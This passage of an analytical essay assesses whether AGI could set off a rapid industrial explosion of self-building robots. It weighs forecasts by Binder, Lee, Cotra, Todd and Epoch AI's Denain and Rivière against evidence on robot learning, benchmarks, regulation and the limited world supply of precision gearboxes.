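Their forecast depends heavily on what they assume about automation. They expect machines to take over tasks gradually while people move to other work, including specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. The essay therefore doesn't forecast what would happen if AI could do all the work in a robot factory, or if governments built such factories as part of an arms race.

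Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument holds even if AI improves quickly. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improves itself. They thought then that researchers were nowhere close to this. METR's later evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that judgement look less safe. In May 2026, they nonetheless repeated in the newsletter their argument that economic effects will be slow, again citing the need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation.

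Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He argues that a few more years make little difference when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AGI to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. A firm doesn't have to redesign itself around an engineer it hires, and an AGI could presumably learn the firm's habits as a new employee does.

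This argument is persuasive for new factories, which can be designed for robots and so avoid much of the conversion that delayed the gains from electricity. An industrial explosion also doesn't require every hospital and law firm to adopt AI, because a fairly small group of manufacturers, miners and builders could begin it. Brooks would call this wishful thinking. He says that electrification, air travel and container shipping each took over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy, and he sees no reason for AI to be different. But unlike those technologies, AGI could by definition do at least the cognitive part of the work of the people who have to adopt it.

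Some economists expect much smaller effects. Binder cites a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. He attributes it only to a Nobel laureate, probably Daron Acemoglu. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. If so, it is a forecast about the chatbots of that period and is of very little use for predicting an economy in which robots can build robots.

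### Regulation and public refusal

Governments can stop machines that work well. *DoorDash Air unveils a drone delivery system* (Popa, 2026) reports that the drone company Manna delivered 300,000 orders over Dublin and Cork, then paused because Ireland had no national policy for such flights. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) reports that Starship operated only where the law explicitly allowed its robots, which then meant ten American states and Washington, D.C. The University of Pittsburgh paused its robot trial after a student who used a wheelchair complained that a robot had partly blocked a kerb ramp.

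The public can refuse robots too. Starship withdrew its delivery robots from the English city of Sheffield in August 2026, five months after they arrived. The company said its pilot had ended and it was reviewing the results, according to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026). Titarenko, in *Повстання проти машин* ("Revolt against the machines"), blames vandalism and residents' fears about privacy and jobs. Machines that could replace most workers would probably meet far stronger opposition than robots that carried takeaway meals. Davidson, Hadshar and Kokotajlo expect people to build the first robot factories by following an AI's orders through an earpiece, but Lee doubts that people would put up with this.

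Binder agrees that regulation would slow robots down, but he thinks it couldn't stop them everywhere, because some country would eventually allow them. If one American state banned them, investors would build in a neighboring one. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. With production doubling every year, a two-year head start would mean four times as much output.

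This is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but it doesn't rule out a long delay. Drone delivery shows how slowly competition can work. Manna is still waiting for an Irish policy, while DoorDash is starting in California, where it can't yet fly its drones out of sight. Robot makers also buy parts from many countries, so a permissive country might still depend on suppliers in stricter ones. Fear of falling behind a military rival would put much more pressure on governments than demand for drone delivery does, and they might then act within a year or two, but only if they believed in the industrial explosion before it had produced much.

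### What would change their minds

Lee said he would watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He would see a rapid rise in production as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If employers could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs without redesigning the work, he could imagine automation reaching 100% after a decade or so. But if robotics advanced quickly and companies still made few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people remained essential.

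Cotra cares less about the shape of the machines. She expects robots of some kind to take over more and more of the work behind AI, from chip plants to power stations, and if they didn't, she would conclude that progress was slower than she thought. She also wants to know whether $100 million could buy an excellent robot hand today, because the answer would help show whether engineers lack the knowledge to build one or just a profitable market for it. If general-purpose robot control stagnated for the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for self-sufficiency through robots, though her other route, through tiny self-copying machines, would still be possible.

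## Whether robots lack better minds or better bodies

Today's robots may be clumsy because of poor control software or because of poor hands, sensors and joints. Which of these is the main obstacle largely determines when robots could start to multiply. If it is software, AGI would make existing robots useful almost at once, and factories could start making more of the designs they already produce. If it is hardware, engineers would have to invent better hands, run them until they broke and fix the faults before it made sense to build factories for them.

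Cotra leans towards thinking that software limits robots more than hardware does. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also argue that a lack of intelligence has held robotics back. Their company develops control software for many kinds of robot, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Lee, drawing partly on Rodney Brooks, thinks the hardware is also far from good enough.

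### How a robot learns a task

A current robot model works in a loop. Cameras record the scene, and sensors in the joints record the position of the robot's limbs. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* also has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. A vision-language model, trained on text and pictures, uses the images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" to choose the next action. A smaller, faster network, known as a policy, turns that action into movements of individual joints. The robot moves, and the loop repeats with new images.

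Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, released in April 2026, includes a language model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The part that produces movements has only 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Helix 02 has a further layer that keeps the robot balanced.

Training often starts with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the person guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate them. Developers can also train on video of people at work, and Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to collect such video with a property company that owns over 100,000 homes. Simulation works well for balance,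 which Figure trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Robots can also practise by trial and error, which can make them better than the people they first imitated.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company's customers repeatedly train a model on recorded demonstrations, watch where the robot goes wrong and record more examples of those cases. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had a two-armed robot that could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in robots of the same type. The robot was helping to build robots, but only with a very small part of the job, which a person could presumably learn in minutes.

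### What the best robots could do in 2026

In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had trained on these three jobs elsewhere but had never seen the homes or the objects in them. A robot had to finish the whole job, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

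Figure also tested a model without its usual first stage of training on recordings of human behaviour, and it succeeded only 9% of the time. The robots had the same bodies in both cases, so better training alone made them about six times as successful.

Even so, Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework. At a 56% success rate per job, a robot would finish all three jobs on fewer than one visit in five. In Figure's videos, tidying a room took about a minute and a half but folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

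In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11, including turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson had assumed that both tasks would require a sense of touch, but the robots had only cameras and simple grippers. He used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says they are at least six years away.

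Robots have completed these challenges, but not reliably. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average success rate at around 52%. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key.

Robots do much better when the job hardly varies. In the longest unaided run that Rivière and Denain describe, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. On more varied laundry, a robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked by itself 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, a person would have to help for nearly five minutes in every hour.

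Rivière and Denain don't think low speed is the main obstacle, because robots can work longer days. A robot working 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours' worth of human work at a third of human speed, but only two hours' worth at a tenth. Davidson and Hadshar's robot does far more than either, at six times as much as a human worker.

An industrial explosion depends more on robots assembling machines than on robots doing housework. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can plug power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors to battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, which is impressive because the cables bend and sag. But as of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case. The closest they found to a robot assembling flat-pack furniture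 was one that held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

The best evidence that robots can adapt to new work comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which reports that the model combined skills from different tasks to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. It also folded laundry with a type of robot from which it had no laundry data. The company calls these first signs of the ability, which seems fair.

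### The shortage of data

Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the gap at 100,000 years, which is roughly how long one person would need to read the text that a large language model learns from. Holson thinks each step towards a more general robot takes about ten times as much data, so days of recording become weeks or months.

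The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Physical Intelligence trained versions of an earlier model, π0.5, with parts of the data missing. In situations unlike its training, the full model followed instructions correctly 94% of the time, compared with 33% for a version trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. Leaving out pictures and text from the web reduced the rate to 80% but made almost no difference to success on familiar tasks.

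Goldberg thinks robots could close the data gap by collecting data at work, once conventional engineering has made them useful enough to employ. A million robots recording day and night would gather 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks. But 20,000 robots would need five years, so this approach would help a large industry much more than a new one.

Companies can collect data by recording people, without waiting for robots. Figure says it now collects about 35 minutes of human behaviour every second, according to 腾讯科技, equivalent to 2,100 people recording without a break. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take 48 years, or five or six if the rate doubled every year. An hour of human behaviour is probably less useful than an hour of robot work, because human hands differ from robot hands and video doesn't record how hard someone is gripping. But the jump from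 9% to 56% in Figure's test suggests that it is still quite useful.

Robots can accumulate practice even faster in simulation. If Figure's 200,000 simulated environments ran at normal speed, they would produce 23 years of practice every hour. However, Rivière and Denain note that simulation is a better guide to the real world for moving around than for handling objects, where contact forces matter. A robot that misplaces its fingers slightly can drop a glass, while an error of the same size in walking rarely causes trouble.

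The data gap also matters less if AI gets better at learning. Cotra expects future systems to need fewer examples and to work out unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and experiments. A 20-year-old apprentice has had only 20 years of data, so not every learner needs 100,000 years of it.

### Whether an AI that can do remote jobs can run a robot

Binder argues that AGI would be able to control robots. Remote jobs as varied as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to predict how objects move. An AI that could do all remote jobs would therefore have the skills to operate a machine.

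Real-time control is the weakest part of this argument. An animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, but a robot that starts to fall has to react immediately. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues estimated that a program needs to respond about 83 times a second to control a legged robot. The language models they tested responded only once every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

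Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models decided what to do. Even then, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. When models had to direct each movement of a robot arm's gripper themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did much better when they could give orders to a policy that another developer had already trained. But the policy usually did better still without a language model supervising it. The strongest models improved the results only on tasks the policy couldn't do alone.

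This doesn't refute Binder, because none of those models could do every remote job. Designing and training robot controllers is largely a computer job, so an AGI could do it even if it were too slow to control the joints directly. Good control software would still arrive some time after AGI, since the AGI would need to collect data and test its controllers on real robots.

Language models have also improved quickly since July. In November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, highest on its index of robot control. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, measures the odds that the leading model would outscore an older one. Those odds had doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September.

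In absolute terms, the models were still poor. On real robots, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use. That would pay a worker earning $30 an hour for nearly four hours on the task. Playground calculates that the top model would finish about nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the previous two years. The higher figure is based on only three months of progress.

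Playground's data partly support Binder's argument. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the two leaders are much better at controlling robots than you would expect from their coding scores, and Playground suspects their developers trained them specifically for it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor but only slightly better at controlling robots. Skill at controlling robots seems to come partly from general ability and partly from deliberate effort by developers.

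Knowing what is in a room doesn't guarantee useful action either. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested AI systems on 60 tasks with simulated robots. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13. In 347 attempts, a model correctly answered every question about the scene and what had happened in it, but in 249 of those it made no measurable progress towards the physical goal.

### Moravec's paradox

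Seeing, walking and grasping often take far more computation than mathematics and logic, even though people find them easier. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to a model of economic growth by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In a numerical example, physical work becomes automatable about 80 years after cognitive work.

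In the example, machines can take over a type of work once there is enough computing power to replace all the human labour of that type, a billion hours a year. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ calculations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. Full automation therefore requires 10²³ calculations a year for cognitive work and 10³⁰ for physical work. The supply of computing power starts at 10²² calculations a year and grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year. At that rate, it takes 11.5 years to grow tenfold, which is enough to automate cognitive work, and 92 years to grow the hundred-million-fold needed for physical work.

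The gap between the two dates depends on just two assumptions: how many times more computation physical work needs, and how fast computing power grows. It equals the natural logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the growth rate. Other values give very different gaps:

| Computation for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Gap if computing grows 22% a year | Gap if computing doubles every year |
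|---|---|---|
| 10 million times (Bara's example) | 81 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 times | 35 years | 10 years |
| 100 times | 23 years | 7 years |

Bara chose a ratio of physical to cognitive computation at the top of the plausible range. His introduction gives 10¹¹ to 10¹³ calculations a second for cognitive tasks and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical ones, so the ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 10 million.

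Actual robots also use far less computing than the example assumes. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 enough to run on an on-board computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. A computer of that kind does fewer than 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so in an hour it does less than a two-thousandth of Bara's 10²¹. Robots with human skill might well need more, but his figure would be justified only if they needed thousands of times more.

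The units are also inconsistent. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² calculations per second, but the example starts with 10²² per year, which is about 32 million times less. If the example started from the larger figure, physical work would become automatable in about six years, and cognitive work would have become automatable about 75 years ago.

In another version, Bara assumes that no amount of computing could automate certain essential physical tasks, which directly implies that people keep a share of income forever. Neither version represents hands or motors, because computing power is all a machine needs to do physical work in the model. The 80-year gap is therefore very weak evidence about when robots will arrive, and no evidence that they need better bodies.

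### What good control could do with today's bodies

There is better evidence that existing bodies could do much more. Zhou and colleagues checked that each of their 60 tasks had at least one successful run, so the 47 that Claude Fable 5.2 failed were all physically possible. Simulated robots also don't wear out or run down their batteries. On another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo-Sim, the leading model in December had a success rate of only about 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

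Teleoperation gives similar evidence from real robots. If a person can steer a robot through a task well enough to record a demonstration, the robot's body can do the task. When a model trained on such demonstrations then fails half the time with the same body, better control could presumably prevent many of the failures. But this evidence covers only the tasks that developers choose, and they are unlikely to choose tasks their grippers can't manage.

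Binder points out that people have done skilled work through machines for decades. Nuclear workers have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic instruments. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robot hands are already better than these hooks, so Binder concludes that robots mainly lack a mind to direct them.

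These examples show that skilled work is possible without good hands, but not that it would be fast or cheap. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. If manipulators were as quick as hands, more firms would presumably have used them, for instance to employ cheaper workers in another country. A farmer with a split hook also usually has one healthy hand.

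Brooks's argument about touch is the most serious challenge to Binder's view. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier summarised it as a problem with both hardware and data, because engineers don't have sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so models can't learn from that data. Holson agrees that touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and much less advanced than cameras. If Brooks is right, more demonstrations from today's robots won't be enough, because the recordings lack the necessary information about touch.

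Cameras have substituted for touch better than Holson expected. When one of Physical Intelligence's robots spreads peanut butter, a camera on its wrist shows the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can judge the force from that. But this requires a clear view, which many assembly and repair jobs don't allow, such as when a mechanic has to feel for a loose nut behind an engine. Collier also mentioned that robots could combine pressure sensors with infrared and other instruments, much as driverless cars use lidar to make up for the limits of their cameras.

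Manufacturers could also avoid many of these jobs by redesigning products and tools. Binder notes that today's factories demand dexterity because people designed them for workers with hands. A robot's tool doesn't need a handle and trigger, because it can bolt straight onto the arm. Designers could replace a hidden nut with a clip that snaps shut. These changes would be fairly easy in a new robot factory but much harder in an old mine or power plant, where robots would have to repair equipment designed for people.

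### Wear, batteries and falls

Better control software can't do much about parts that break. Figure's humanoids worked at a BMW plant, and the investment research firm Sacra reports that the main reliability lessons concerned the electronics in their forearms and wrists. Figure redesigned those parts for its next model. Wrists and hands are hard to make reliable because they pack many small moving parts and wires into little space and hit things most often.

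Batteries are a smaller problem, at least in factories. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. A robot that works for two hours and charges for one is available for 16 hours a day, so a factory would need 50% more robots to keep every position filled around the clock. Robots that stay in one place can plug in. Short battery life matters more for forestry or repairing remote power lines.

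Brooks worries that a humanoid could fall on someone. Falls are dangerous mainly because of the energy involved. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions is eight times as heavy and has twice as far to fall, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Holson adds that even staying upright takes fast, forceful leg movements that could hurt people nearby. Holson prefers to put arms and a head on a wheeled base, which doesn't collapse if it loses power. That would suit most factory floors, though not ladders or rough ground.

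Durability testing could delay the first robots worth copying even if AGI designed them, because nobody can be sure how long a robot hand will last without running it. Suppose a hand has to work for 5,000 hours to be worth its price. One full test takes about seven months of continuous running, so three rounds of testing and redesign take nearly two years, however quickly the AI redesigns the hand. Engineers can shorten this by testing many designs at once and running them harder than normal, but they risk missing faults that develop slowly. On these assumptions, the delay would be months or a few years. A delay of several decades, as Lee expects, would be plausible only if good hands need new materials or sensors that even an AGI would struggle to invent.

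## How fast factories and parts can be supplied

Suppose engineers have built a robot worth mass-producing, and ordinary managers and workers have to make it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the world's car factories could make about a billion robots a year. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he compares cars and robots by weight. A year's 90 million cars, at roughly 1,500 kg each, weigh as much as 1.7 billion humanoids of 80 kg. Todd assumes that only half of this capacity would be usable, which leaves about 840 million robots, or roughly a billion.

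He thinks this might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. If car factories can't make robots, he expects it to take much longer, about 17 years at one doubling a year. It would take 44 years at 30% a year, which he says many large companies have sustained.

Binder's six-week payback time suggests that buyers would have good reason to want this many robots. Todd expects that running a humanoid will eventually cost less than $1 an hour, including repairs, electricity and AI. If a humanoid could do a worker's job at that price, demand for them would rise suddenly and sharply.

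One reader of Todd's article replied that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A car plant assembles motors, pumps and seats from several layers of suppliers, and it stops when one of them runs out of memory chips. The reader added that robots need much finer parts than cars, that workers would have to calibrate each one, and that people still build such machines by hand. On this view, the scale-up would take 20 years.

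The claim about hand-building is already out of date. The Shanghai company EYOU Robot sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The point about suppliers is much stronger, and it can be tested by counting the parts.

### How fast production has grown in emergencies

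In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) made such a count for Epoch AI, estimating how many robots the world could make if robots became able to do most manual work in the next few years. They mostly set aside robots that help to build more robots, since these would matter only once large numbers were at work. They also assumed that human engineers and managers would run everything without help from superintelligence. Their estimate is therefore a baseline for how fast people could scale up production by themselves.

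They began with past emergencies. The table gives their figures for how much annual production multiplied each year before and after demand jumped. The last column converts the figure for after the jump into a doubling time for annual production.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
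| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighters are at the top of that range, since their multiplier of 2.8 was about 2.2 times the usual 1.25. Rubber is well above the range, and drones are below it.

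The drone figure looks too low. Makers of these drones started in small workshops and came to produce more than 2 million a year. At 1.32-fold a year, growing to that level from even 20,000 a year would take nearly 17 years. The figure may describe a wider category of drones. If so, the war in Ukraine is stronger evidence for fast growth than the table suggests, at least for machines simple enough to build without a special factory.

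To apply the range to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the demand shock arrives. Production was about 16,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every six months, but they assume the doubling time lengthens to nine months because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. A nine-month doubling time means 2.5-fold growth a year, which the shock would raise to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years at that pace, production would be 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million. Growth at the pace of wartime rubber would give about 20 million, so leaving rubber out of the range makes little difference.

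The wartime cases may understate or overstate how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace workers would be worth far more than tanks, so companies would have stronger reasons to solve each problem quickly. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while a robot company can't order a gear manufacturer to drop its other customers. The rubber programme also took four years to build an industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

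### Building and staffing the factories

Production can't rise much above its existing trend until new factories are built. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think builders in China with unlimited money could finish a factory in 6 to 9 months at best, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more.

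Western companies could save time with Todd's shortcut of refitting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant, which has 3 million square feet of floor, from petrol cars to electric ones. A refit would save little time in China, where builders can put up a new plant almost as quickly. Installing and testing the production equipment takes most of the time, and a refit still requires that work.

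Denain and Rivière estimated the floor space needed using RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière assumed that it would reach 60% of that target, or 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car factories produce about 0.1 cars per square foot per year. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or ten square kilometres. Denain and Rivière compare this to 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas.

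These numbers give a much lower answer than Todd's. If car plants make 0.1 cars per square foot, then 90 million cars a year take about 900 million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot, the same space would produce about 80 million humanoids, even if carmakers gave up all of it. Todd's method gives 1.7 billion before he halves it. Nearly all of the gap arises because Todd converts cars to robots by weight, and a car weighs about 19 times as much as a robot. He in effect assumes that the floor space for one car could make 19 robots, while Denain and Rivière assume that it could make about one.

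The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A robot takes up much less room than a car on an assembly line, but it has more joints to assemble and test. Denain and Rivière's figure also depends on one company's production target, which is at least 20 times what its factory makes now. But even 80 million robots a year would be 5,000 times 2025 production, so floor space wouldn't limit robot makers for some years.

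Labour wouldn't limit how fast robot factories could open. Denain and Rivière estimate that 20 large factories would need 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Companies could train most of the factory staff during construction. The staffing estimate may be too low, since Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 people across the 20 factories' 110 million square feet. Even that is far fewer than the car industry employs. These figures cover only the factories that assemble the robots, and their suppliers would need many more workers and buildings.

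### Why gearboxes run out first

Suppliers already make most robot parts in enormous numbers. Each year the world produces about 7 billion cameras, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. Building ten million robots would hardly affect these markets.

Reducers, the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, are the parts in tightest supply. Small electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, whereas a knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A 100-to-1 reducer turns the joint at a hundredth of the motor's speed, with nearly a hundred times the turning force. It also has to fit inside a limb and have almost no looseness, because a slight wobble at the shoulder becomes a large error at the hand.

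Humanoids use three types:

- **Planetary reducers** have small gears that circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. They are strong, and suit joints that carry weight, such as the hips.
- **Cycloidal reducers** have an off-centre shaft that pushes a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins, so that the disc slowly rotates. They are common in elbows.
- **Strain wave reducers**, also called harmonic drives, have an oval plug that turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth, for a ratio of 100 to 1. They are compact enough for wrists.

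Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has 22 reducers: 6 planetary, 4 cycloidal and 12 strain wave. The world makes about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave reducers a year. The planetary and cycloidal reducers would each be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, and the strain wave reducers for a million. Making more of only one type would therefore not help much.

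The next table gives Denain and Rivière's ceilings for the scarcest parts, along with how much supply would have to grow for 10 million humanoids a year and for a billion.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 10 million | Growth needed for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold | 2,000-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold | 2,000-fold |
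| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Torque sensors (which measure turning force) | 1.25 million | 8-fold | 800-fold |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure joint angle) | 1.25 million | 8-fold | 800-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold | 670-fold |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4-fold | 400-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold | 270-fold |
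| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold | 220-fold |

All these ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire world supply. In practice they would compete with other buyers, including the makers of industrial robot arms, who build about 570,000 arms a year and also need reducers. But the ceilings could also be too low, because public data on these parts are scarce and Denain and Rivière think they have probably undercounted some of them.

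Todd's billion robots would need 22 billion reducers a year, about 1,300 times the 17 million that the world makes now. Reaching that number would take just over ten doublings, or about ten years if production doubled annually and about five if it doubled every six months. The world's industry clearly handles enough metal by weight to make a billion robots, but very little of that metal goes through machines that can cut gears finely enough. Even batteries would become a problem at that scale. At Todd's estimate of 0.3 kilowatts per humanoid, giving a billion robots five hours of battery life would take three-quarters of today's battery production.

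Todd allowed for something like this when he wrote that a particular input, such as a type of sensor, might become the bottleneck. His estimate is a reasonable measure of general manufacturing capacity, but a poor guide to how soon robots could be produced unless the precision suppliers can grow as fast as the carmakers can convert their factories.

### Three years after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière used factory delays and parts supply to forecast humanoid production. If a massive demand shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. By then, they think, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on time. More than 15 million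 would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

Reducer makers could reach the lower figure without an emergency effort, since their existing plans already point to at least twice today's production by 2028 and four times by 2030. For the higher figures, Denain and Rivière suppose that a demand shock could raise reducer production 10-fold to 30-fold. Over three years, that means multiplying production by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is ambitious, but American fighter production grew at close to that rate.

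Production of machines with simpler joints could grow sooner. Denain and Rivière expect 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, and think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable. Neither would replace many factory workers, but either could matter a good deal for inspection or war.

Getting from there to a billion humanoids a year would take several more years. Suppose production reached 10 million a year, the top of the plausible range, at the end of 2030. Reaching a billion a year would require another hundredfold rise, or 6.6 doublings. That would take until early 2034 if production grew as fast as wartime American tank production, or until the middle of 2037 if it doubled once a year. To reach a billion a year within Todd's five years, production would have to double about every three and a half months through 2031 and 2032, much faster than in any of the wartime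 cases.

This makes Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years for 100 million or a billion robots look rather slow if the industry faces a demand shock, at least for the lower number. If production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million within about three years. It also shows how much Kokotajlo's figure of a billion robots a year within a year of superintelligence depends on superintelligence, since people working as hard as they did in the Second World War would still need at least six years from the shock to reach that rate.

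### What could raise the ceiling

Production of reducers is easier to expand than production of computer chips, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and their makers don't need clean rooms. Production has been small largely because few people wanted robots, and several companies are already finding ways to make more reducers.

The German company Schaeffler plans to press strain wave reducers into shape instead of cutting them, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). Pressing takes seconds rather than minutes. Schaeffler says it also lowers manufacturing costs by more than 25% and uses less than a quarter of the material. The company has an interest in promoting the method, but it has supplied more than 2 million pressed reducers over the past ten years, drawing on its work for the car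 industry. If the new ones last as long in a robot's knee as cut ones, each production line could make many times more reducers.

Faster gear-making won't remove all the slow steps. At a robotics conference in Beijing in August 2026, Schaeffler's head in China, Chen Xiangbin, said that workers still have to fit dozens of bolts in every joint (Science and Technology Daily, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, 2026). At 30 bolts a joint, a robot with 22 joints would need 660. Another executive there said that some parts aren't on the market, so robot makers have to develop their own. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says that the suppliers of many critical parts are at an early stage of readiness for large-scale production.

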